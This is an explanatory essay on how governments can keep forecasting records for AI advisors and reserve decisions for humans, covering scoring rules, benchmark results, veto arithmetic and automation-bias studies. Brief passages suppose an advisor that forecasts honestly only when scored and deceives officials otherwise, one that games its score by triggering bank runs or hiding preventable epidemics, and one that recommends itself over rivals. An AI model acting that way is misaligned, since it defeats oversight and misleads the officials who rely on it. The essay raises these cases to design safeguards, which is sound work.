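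Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, already publishes something close to such a record. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, along with the AI systems' reasoning. It also shows which questions changed after the forecasts were made.

### The Brier score

The usual score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

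(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The office averages this score over all the questions, and lower is better. An advisor that is always certain and always right scores 0, and one that always says 50% scores 0.25. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that ForecastBench, a leading test of AI forecasters, converts the score to a percentage, with 50% for always saying 50% and 100% for perfect foresight.

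Suppose an advisor gives three events probabilities of 80%, 30% and 90%, and only the first happens. Its scores are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, which average 0.31. It would have done better by giving 50% every time, because its confident mistake on the third event outweighed the two good forecasts.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If an advisor believes that an event has probability q but reports p, the score it should expect is

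q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. An advisor that puts the probability at 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 90% and 0.30 if it reports 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when an honest report gets the best expected score. Some reasonable-looking rules aren't proper. If the office used the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same advisor would have an expected score of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so it would do best to exaggerate.

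Metaculus scores forecasts with a proper logarithmic rule. When it compares two forecasters on an event that happens, the first forecaster's score is 100 × ln(a/b), where a and b are their respective probabilities. A forecaster who said 80% when a rival said 70% gains 13 points if the event happens and loses 41 if it doesn't.

A prize that rewards only first place can remove the incentive to forecast honestly, because a forecaster who is no better than the others may need some lucky extreme guesses to win. Ministries would create the same problem if they gave every contract to the top-ranked advisor.

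### Calibration

An advisor is well calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts, so that about 70% of the events it calls 70% likely happen. Officials can then take its numbers at face value, but calibration alone doesn't show that an advisor knows much. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament in which about a third of the yes-or-no questions resolved as yes. An advisor that answered 33% every time would have been well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.22. An equally well-calibrated advisor that gave an 80% chance to a third of the questions and a 10% chance to the rest would have had a better score, 0.11.

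Poor calibration is fairly easy to correct. If events that an advisor calls 90% likely happen only 75% of the time, the office can read the advisor's 90% as 75%. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that fitting a correction curve to past forecasts improved the Brier scores of Metaculus's bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The gain is modest because the correction adds no knowledge about the events.

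### How AI forecasters compare with people

The usual human benchmark is superforecasters, people whose tournament records place them among the world's most accurate forecasters. In October 2025 they still clearly led GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101.

By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, generates its "dataset" questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and takes its "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's system was also one of the first to rank above them on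 market questions. Seventeen AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early table that covers only dataset questions and requires at least 225 resolved questions per entry.

Those superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate how they would do today, and it warns that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier trials found that teams do better than individuals. The criticism is fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result.

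AI systems on ForecastBench may be copying market prices, which a ministry could read for free without an AI advisor. ForecastBench gave GPT-4.5 the current market prices, and its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that 442 did worse than the price they had been given. None reliably beat the price after Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came close.

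Each time, Metaculus chooses a new team of ten human "Pros" for their excellent records. It hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, and selects the ten bots that face the Pros by ranking the bots on separate questions.

| Season | Pros' lead in points per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
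| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | roughly −6 to 6.5 |

The spring result covers 99 shared questions. The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is calculated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. A lead of 20 points means that when the bots gave 50% to the actual outcome, the Pros typically gave it 61%. A lead of 0.26 points is the difference between 50% and 50.1%. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, but in summer only four did.

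On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the contest covers only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, likens such results to exhibition matches.

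Across these results, the best AI systems forecast about as well as expert humans, and better than most other people, on questions that resolve within months. They are also far cheaper. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, one of the AI companies, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

Wilson's summer results also show how useful a record can be. The ten bots that Metaculus had selected by score nearly matched the Pros, but a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind them. A government that pooled every advisor it could find would have done much worse than one that checked their records first.

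### Records of claims that are not forecasts

Most advice isn't given as a probability with a date attached. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* proposes "reliability tracking", which would let readers look up how well someone's past statements on a topic have held up, and would attach warnings to sources with bad records. An AI system could collect statements, pick out those specific enough to check, and compare them with what happened. But a source could protect its record by being vague. Nobody can mark "rates may rise" as wrong, so a fair tracker would have to report how much of a source's advice was too vague to score.

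In *Project ideas*, Finnveden argues for starting such records early. Reputations take years to build, and people will find it easier to agree on a test before they know which side AI advisors will take on controversial questions. Afterwards, those who dislike the answers will have a reason to reject the test. He also suggests using questions whose answers are known but hidden from the AI system to discover which methods of reasoning work, then applying those methods to questions without known answers. It is unclear whether a method that predicts elections well would also work for ethics. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that where nobody can check the answers, training may produce tools that satisfy people instead of informing them.

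Finnveden also suggests a non-partisan agency, modelled on the Congressional Budget Office, that would use the best available AI to advise on policy. The Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost of American legislation. Finnveden cites a survey in which more than 30 economists agreed that the office had issued credible forecasts for both parties' proposals, and none disagreed. An AI agency could aim for a similar reputation by publishing forecasts for both parties' bills and scoring them in the same way.

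*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods" in statements of every kind. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. Independent institutions would test systems before release and judge disputed statements afterwards. This standard would cover a false claim about a drug's side effects, which a forecasting record would miss. But a body that rules on what is true would be a tempting target for anyone who wanted to control public opinion, so it would need the same safeguards as the advisors it judged.

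### Consistency checks

Some errors are detectable before any outcome is known, because an advisor's answers contradict one another. An auditor can ask related questions in separate conversations and check the answers against the rules of probability:

- The chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%.
- An event can't be more likely by June than by December.
- Two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.
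- The same question in different words, or from a different user, should get the same answer.

Suppose an advisor gives a treaty a 60% chance of passing and, in another conversation, a 55% chance of failing. An auditor can replace these with 52.5% and 47.5%. If the treaty passes, the sum of the two Brier scores falls from 0.4625 to 0.4513. If it fails, the sum falls from 0.5625 to 0.5513. The corrected pair scores better either way, so even without knowing which forecast was further off, the auditor knows that the advisor made an error.

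Consistency checks also work on questions that no outcome will settle. An advisor that puts the chance of a recession at 20% if a tax passes and 10% if it doesn't should put the overall chance between 10% and 20%. An answer of 30% reveals a mistake even if parliament never votes on the tax. Asking GPT-4o the same question as different users would probably have exposed its flattery in 2025.

An advisor can pass consistency checks and still be wrong. For example, one that gives every treaty a 90% chance of passing and a 10% chance of failing is consistent even if most treaties fail. Finnveden notes a related danger, which is that someone who believes one conspiracy theory and uses AI to make their beliefs consistent may end up believing several, because the first often makes sense only if the others are true.

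### How many questions a record needs

Suppose one advisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and another on 75%. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, needs about this many questions for each advisor:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

At the spring tournament's rate of 99 shared questions every four months, that would take more than four years. Giving both advisors the same questions reduces the number needed if their errors overlap. If exactly one of them is right on only 15% of the questions, about 460 shared questions are enough. Scoring probabilities instead of right and wrong answers can also help, but in spring Metaculus couldn't tell its ten best bots apart after up to 297 questions.

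Splitting a record by subject makes the samples much smaller. The spring questions covered 17 categories, so the 99 that the Pros answered average fewer than six per category. Some subjects also provide less evidence than their question counts suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts treat these errors as a single mistake, because AI's abilities tend to advance together. If they are right, a hundred questions about AI may provide little more evidence than one.

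Even a perfect record is limited evidence of reliability. An advisor that fails once in 1,000 cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A clean record of that length therefore shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If the advisor answers a million questions a day, it could still fail almost a thousand times daily. This estimate also assumes that the 3,000 cases resemble later ones.

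### Rare disasters

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year. One advisor correctly says 1%, and another says 0.1%. There is an 82% chance that twenty years pass without the catastrophe, and in that case the complacent advisor has the better score.

The Brier score barely penalizes this kind of mistake. Understating the risk tenfold worsens the expected score by only 0.00008, while giving a fair coin a 60% chance of heads worsens it by 0.01, more than 100 times as much. The logarithmic rule penalizes the understated risk much more heavily, by about 1.4 points on average on Metaculus's scale, compared with about 2 for the coin. A record of rare dangers should therefore use the logarithmic rule, although no scoring rule can make up for the lack of evidence about events that haven't happened.

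Forecasts about related, more common events are a partial substitute. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved by mid-2025, and that the two groups had done about equally well overall. A government can't use that result to decide which group to believe about extinction.

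### Advice about what to do

Policymakers mostly want to know what will happen if they choose one option over another, but they can observe the outcome of only the option they choose. For example, an energy ministry that kept an old power station on standby over the winter will never find out how the winter would have gone without it.

Conditional forecasts can be scored when their condition comes true, but an accurate forecast doesn't show that the condition caused the outcome. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a forecaster might correctly predict a weak economy if the Democrats win an election, because a weak economy would help them win. This doesn't mean that voting for them harms the economy. An AI system could try to separate causation from correlation by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team.

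The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. It is now testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. With real policies, researchers can make a similar comparison only when governments first try a measure in randomly chosen places. Until there is better evidence, a high score on ordinary forecasts is a weak reason to trust an advisor's policy recommendations.

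### New versions and advisors that know they are being scored

A forecasting record goes out of date when the developer replaces the model, since the new version may be better on average but worse on the subject a ministry cares about. Keeping the old version only partly solves this. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a test in which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. A record should therefore list each version separately, and an office could run the old and new versions side by side for a few months before switching.

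The version of an AI system entered in a forecasting contest may also differ from the one the public uses. In 2025, an employee rewrote Grok's instructions and changed what its users saw. A forecasting bot built on the same model, but with its own instructions, might have scored as well as before.

A deceptive advisor with aims of its own could forecast honestly in contests and mislead officials on the one decision that mattered to it. Contest questions are easy to recognise, and Metaculus begins the standard instructions for its own bots by telling the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job. To make this deception harder, an office could also score ordinary advice by having people extract predictions from a random sample of real answers, without warning the advisor. But a system that lied only once, about something nobody could check in time, would still have an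 excellent record.

### Gaming, secrecy and forecasts that change the outcome

Good questions take work to write, and some still have to be annulled, as Metaculus did with 30 of its 327 spring questions. Questions about share prices can be generated automatically with almost no effort, but officials seldom need the answers. Good Judgment prefers to collect topics from people who have decisions to make, which produces fewer but more useful questions.

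Forecasters also look for weaknesses in the scoring. Some questions on Metaculus ask for a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month. Bot makers raised their scores by putting probability only on whole numbers and none on the fractions between them. Human forecasters could not easily do this because they draw their forecasts on a screen. Metaculus changes the format when it discovers such cases. A company can also enter many versions of its system and advertise the luckiest. If 20 versions are exactly as good as a rival, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significantly better at the usual 5% level.

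Governments can't publish every forecast right away. A public estimate of when an ally's government will fall could cause a diplomatic crisis. A ministry could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each forecast on the day it is made, and the forecast itself years later. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the forecast, but it later lets readers check that nobody altered the text. An outside auditor would have to make sure that the ministry eventually released every forecast, including the embarrassing ones. Private customers have less reason to disclose anything. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the quickest buyers of AI forecasts are hedge funds, which profit from knowing what others don't.

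A trusted forecast can also change the event it predicts. If a famous advisor gives a bank a 40% chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If the advisor warns of an epidemic and the government prevents it, the warning looks like a mistake. An advisor aiming for a high score would have a reason to start bank runs and keep quiet about preventable epidemics. Forethought thinks this will become serious only when people trust AI forecasters a great deal. The office could delay publication, or ask for separate forecasts with and without a government response, though only one of the two could be scored.

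### When everyone follows the top scorer

The more successful a record is, the more people will choose the same advisor. Forethought calls one version of this danger "trust lock-in", in which an advisor that wins trust early keeps it because people keep using it and because it recommends itself over its rivals. A government that used contracts to secure redundancy could lose it as each ministry switched to the leading advisor.

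The evidence rarely justifies relying on only one AI forecaster, because the leaders are often hard to tell apart, as Metaculus's ten best bots were in the spring. A published table should show such ties so that buyers can choose among the leaders based on who owns them and how they were built.

The leading bots may also be more alike than they appear. The top ten outside bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their systems, and nine used GPT-5.4. The highest-placed bot with open code includes xAI's Grok because Grok's errors overlap less with those of other models. A public record could encourage this variety by publishing how often each pair of advisors are both wrong on the same question, alongside their individual scores.

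On subjects where outcomes arrive often and soon, forecasting records protect best against shared error because they can reveal that every advisor is wrong in the same direction. They can also expose manipulation or tampering that affects scored questions, though usually only after people have acted on the advice. Consistency checks can sometimes expose it earlier. If a government loses access to an advisor, the records help it choose a replacement but don't ensure that one is available. They offer little protection against an advisor that deceives people only when it isn't being scored. To keep useful records, a government has to pay people to write and resolve hundreds of questions a year, let outsiders see its advisors' mistakes, and avoid giving all its business to whichever advisor ranks first.

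## Decisions reserved for humans

Even an AI advisor with an excellent forecasting record can be wrong about an irreversible action. One protection is a decision right, the formal authority that the law gives a particular person or institution to approve, refuse or reverse an action. AI advisors have no power to decide, so a human already makes every decision formally, but that human may do little more than sign. How much a decision right protects people depends on when its holder can step in and what happens if they do nothing.

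### Five kinds of decision right

| Kind | If the human does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The action doesn't happen | A judge must sign a warrant before police search a house |
| Veto | The action goes ahead | A health minister has two days to stop a hospital from closing a ward |
| Later reversal | The action stands | An official can restore a benefit that the office has stopped |
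| Expiry unless renewed | The action ends on a fixed date | Emergency powers lapse unless parliament extends them |
| Judgment without AI advice, or before it | The decision waits | A doctor writes down a diagnosis before reading the AI's |

Overworked people often do nothing, so it matters a lot whether an action goes ahead by default. Requiring prior approval is safer when a wrong action would be disastrous and waiting does little harm. A veto is better when delay does more harm, but it fails if the person who holds it is ill or never gets the message. Reversing decisions later takes the least work, because officials review only the cases that seem to have gone wrong, but it can't undo a demolition or a patient's death.

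Expiry dates help when people would struggle to admit that an earlier decision was a mistake, because they only have to let it lapse. Renewal can still become a formality. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether the Act's temporary powers should continue, and the Commons approved them each time.

Approvals and vetoes can stop an action, but they can't supply one that the advisor failed to recommend. If a flood model wrongly advises a town to stay put, the mayor has nothing to veto, and she will notice the error only if somebody has assessed the river separately. Requiring officials to reach their own view before seeing the advice gives them something to compare it with. Barring AI advice altogether goes further, but it gives up good advice along with the bad and is hard to enforce when officials have chatbots on their phones.

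### European law and nuclear weapons

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or help police assess evidence. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily. When a system identifies someone remotely, for instance by matching a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. European or national law can exempt police and border authorities from the two-person requirement.

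These duties have not yet started because amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

The Act also bars some advice outright. Since February 2025, it has banned the use of AI in the EU to predict whether a person will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on their profile or personality traits. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime.

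The best-known decision reserved for humans is the use of nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China's official summary included the same point (Dawn, *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’*).

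The commitment covers the decision but not the advice behind it. A president could keep full control of the launch order while depending on AI to warn of an attack, estimate the enemy's intentions and list possible responses. Each country would also find it hard to verify what software the other's commanders use.

### When a veto pays

Suppose a share p of an advisor's recommendations are bad. A human reviewer catches a fraction c of the bad ones and wrongly blocks a fraction f of the good ones. Carrying out a bad recommendation costs H, and blocking a good one costs B. For each recommendation, the veto saves pcH on average and costs (1 − p)fB, so it pays only if

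H/B > (1 − p)f / (pc).

If 1% of the advice is bad, and the reviewer catches 30% of it but blocks 10% of the good advice, the right-hand side is (0.99 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.30) = 33. Out of 10,000 recommendations, the reviewer stops 30 of the 100 bad ones and 990 of the 9,900 good ones, or 33 good ones for every bad one. The veto is therefore worthwhile only if a bad action does more than 33 times as much harm as blocking a good one.

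There is also an upper limit. The reviewer misses 70 of the 100 bad recommendations, and if those do enough damage, it would be better not to act on the advisor's recommendations at all. That would cost (1 − p)B per recommendation, so the veto is the better choice only if

H/B < (1 − p)(1 − f) / (p(1 − c)),

which is about 127 here. The table shows how the range changes with the inputs.

| Bad advice | Share of it caught | Good advice blocked | Veto is best when a bad action costs |
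|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 10% | 33 to 127 times a blocked good one |
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 3 to 12 times |
| 0.1% | 30% | 10% | 333 to 1,284 times |
| 1% | 60% | 10% | 16.5 to 223 times |
| 1% | 30% | 1% | 3.3 to 140 times |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 1.1 to 980 times |
| 1% | 10% | 10% | No range |

In the last row, the reviewer blocks good and bad advice equally often, which is no better than blocking at random. The third row shows that a veto is harder to justify when the advisor is more reliable, so the case for one weakens if AI improves. Reducing false alarms can lower the threshold further than catching more errors can. A reviewer who caught every bad recommendation but still blocked a tenth of the good ones would only lower the threshold from 33 to 9.9.

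The range helps determine which kind of decision right to use. For decisions below it, officials can follow the AI's advice and rely on reversing the decision later. For decisions above it, such as a nuclear strike that could be launched on a false warning, human review of the AI's recommendation is too weak a protection. Those decisions should rest on evidence that people have assessed without the AI.

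An office can lower the threshold by reviewing only suspicious cases, such as those on which two advisors disagree. If 10% of those recommendations are bad, the threshold drops to 3, although the office will miss every error that the advisors share. Letting people revise and resubmit a blocked proposal also helps, because a wrong refusal then only delays a good action. The time spent on review raises the threshold. If the time lost to each review does a tenth as much harm as blocking a good action, the threshold doubles from 33 to 66.

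### Green's critique of human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, doubts that reviewers can do what such rules require. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm's output, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

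Green found two flaws in these policies. The evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight required of them. As a result, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, since agencies and vendors can blame the human overseer when something goes wrong. American agencies made a similar assumption when they downgraded AI uses because the system was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

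He would make agencies, rather than individual overseers, responsible for showing that an algorithm is safe to use. An agency would first have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. An agency could still propose a veto, but it would need to know figures like those in the table before relying on it.

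### Humans and AI together, compared with the better of the two

The largest review of the evidence supports part of Green's argument. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

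People with AI help did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The losses came from tasks where people chose among fixed options. Tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could have been due to chance.

People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments found both outcomes using the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse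 at judging when to overrule it. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how most vetoes work. The findings therefore suggest that as AI advisors become more accurate than officials, giving officials the last word will usually make decisions less accurate. This may already be true of doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through case descriptions. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it.

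Despite these results, there is still a case for reserving decisions for humans. The results varied enormously between experiments, and the experiments tested fairly ordinary tasks, so they provide little evidence about an advisor that somebody has tampered with or one that fails rarely but disastrously. A government also can't always know in advance whether its officials or its AI will be better at a new kind of problem. But most of the evidence is against the claim that human control makes everyday decisions more accurate.

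### Whether people notice faulty advice

A veto works only if its holder notices when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
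|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If a veto had these catch rates and the other inputs stayed the same, the threshold of 33 would rise to 50 for the inexperienced radiologists and fall to 22 for the very experienced ones. Experience helps considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists followed the machine's wrong suggestions more than half the time. The suggestions were simulated, so the rates in a real hospital may differ.

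Training people about AI doesn't solve the problem of automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, summarised in NEJM Clinician, of 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They assessed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. For half the physicians, researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's answers. The faulty advice lowered the physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, according to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026). Article 14 requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, but awareness did not protect these physicians, who had more preparation than most officials will get.

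A second trial by the same team had more success with a different kind of warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it faulty. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three language models of different families. These physicians reasoned significantly better than those who saw only the advice. Redundancy is useful here because extra advisors can direct a person's limited attention to the cases that need it. However, the light will wrongly show green when the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

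Advice can also correct people. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), individual physicians with AI help corrected between 35% and 47% of the diagnoses they had first got wrong, though they sometimes abandoned correct ones. People may also defer to AI less at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment of a patient with notes by physicians who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This suggests that the physicians did not copy the assessment wholesale, but it does not show whether they would have caught a serious error in it.

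### Pooling separate judgments

A human with a veto can only accept or reject the AI's answer. Institutions can instead ask both the human and the AI for an answer and combine the two, which works well when they make different mistakes.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2,133 medical cases with 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed the five most likely diagnoses for the same cases. The physicians and models did not see each other's answers.

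The researchers gave each diagnosis a score of 1 if a source ranked it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. They multiplied each score by a weight based on how accurate that kind of source had been on other cases, then added up the results for each diagnosis. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia and then a blood clot, while a model with a weight of 1.2 lists a blood clot and then heart failure. The blood clot gets 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, pneumonia gets 1 and heart failure gets 0.6, so the combined answer is a blood clot, although the physician ranked it second.

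Mixed groups of physicians and models diagnosed more accurately than single physicians, single models, physician-only groups and model-only groups. The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians, yet adding a physician still helped. The models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and a physician named it in 30% to 38% of those. Physicians missed it in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those. Adding even the weakest model, which was worse than the average physician, generally improved the result slightly.

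All five models are now old, and physicians may have less to add to better ones. But the study shows why a person can be worth including even when the AI is more accurate. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the human usually had to pick out the AI's errors. The physicians in this study only had to do their own work, which a formula then combined with the models' output.

The method requires the human and the AI to answer before either sees the other's answer. Having the human go first is not enough if the AI then reads what the human wrote. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a trial in which the model gave every one of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. A minister who tells an AI advisor her view before asking for its opinion will probably hear much of that view back.

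Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how often clinicians and a model err on the same cases before adopting the model. Clinicians record their diagnosis without AI, the model receives the same information, and evaluators count the cases where only one is wrong and those where both are. In their example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong on 9.5%, the model on 7.5% and both on 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.71%, so the model is a poorer check than its accuracy suggests. They would reject a model if shared errors were more than, say, 1.2 times as frequent as independent errors would produce, and would send disagreements to a second clinician who has not seen either answer.

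This test is sensible but demanding. At those error rates, a model whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could collect 20,000 cases with a confirmed diagnosis, and any that did would have to repeat the audit after every significant update to the model.

Shared advice can make people's errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time, and majority votes among them were right 70.5% of the time. If their errors had been independent, majorities would have been right 75.6% of the time. People who had AI help during the task were more accurate, their remaining errors were more varied, and pooling their answers improved accuracy more. The AI may have corrected mistakes that many of them had in common. But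 a wrong suggestion would pull everyone towards the same error, as it did with the radiologists.

### What makes the right real

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar did not confirm the launch. His superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping his log properly.

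Petrov had little time, but he had a separate source of information. An official who sees only an AI advisor's summary can check whether the summary is coherent, but not whether it is true. To use their decision-making authority well, the official needs the underlying evidence, access to people outside the advisor's influence, and ideally an advisor from another supplier. These safeguards matter more because AI systems can already out-argue expert human persuaders.

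Most officials who approve recommendations face a more ordinary problem, time pressure. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green's remark that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. An officer who must approve 120 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, the office can hire five times as many officers or have each officer review a fifth of the cases, but asking them to review every case more carefully won't work.

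Practice is harder to arrange, because an advisor that is right 99% of the time gives its reviewers few errors to learn from. An office can plant known errors in the queue and remove them before anyone acts, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. This keeps reviewers alert and lets the office measure the catch rate used in the veto calculation. With 100 planted errors and a true catch rate of 30%, the measured rate will usually fall within nine percentage points of the true rate. The office should also check a sample of refusals, since a reviewer can catch every planted error by blocking everything.

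Reviewers also need to be able to refuse without damaging their careers, since following the AI is usually the safer choice for them. Civil service rules could protect reviewers who refuse in good faith and record their reasons, and could also require written reasons for approving high-stakes actions. Managers could still judge reviewers on a full year of decisions. Otherwise, refusing everything would become the safest choice, and the false alarms would make the veto worthless.

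### Rivals who defer faster

The most serious objection to reserving decisions for humans is that competitors may not do the same. A company that waits for a manager's approval may lose customers to one that acts on AI advice within seconds, and an army that waits for a general may lose the battle. If the AI is also more accurate than the people who review it, as in half of Vaccaro's comparison, the rival that defers to the AI will make better and faster decisions. Leaders who want to keep humans in charge may drop the requirement for human approval because they expect their rivals to drop it.

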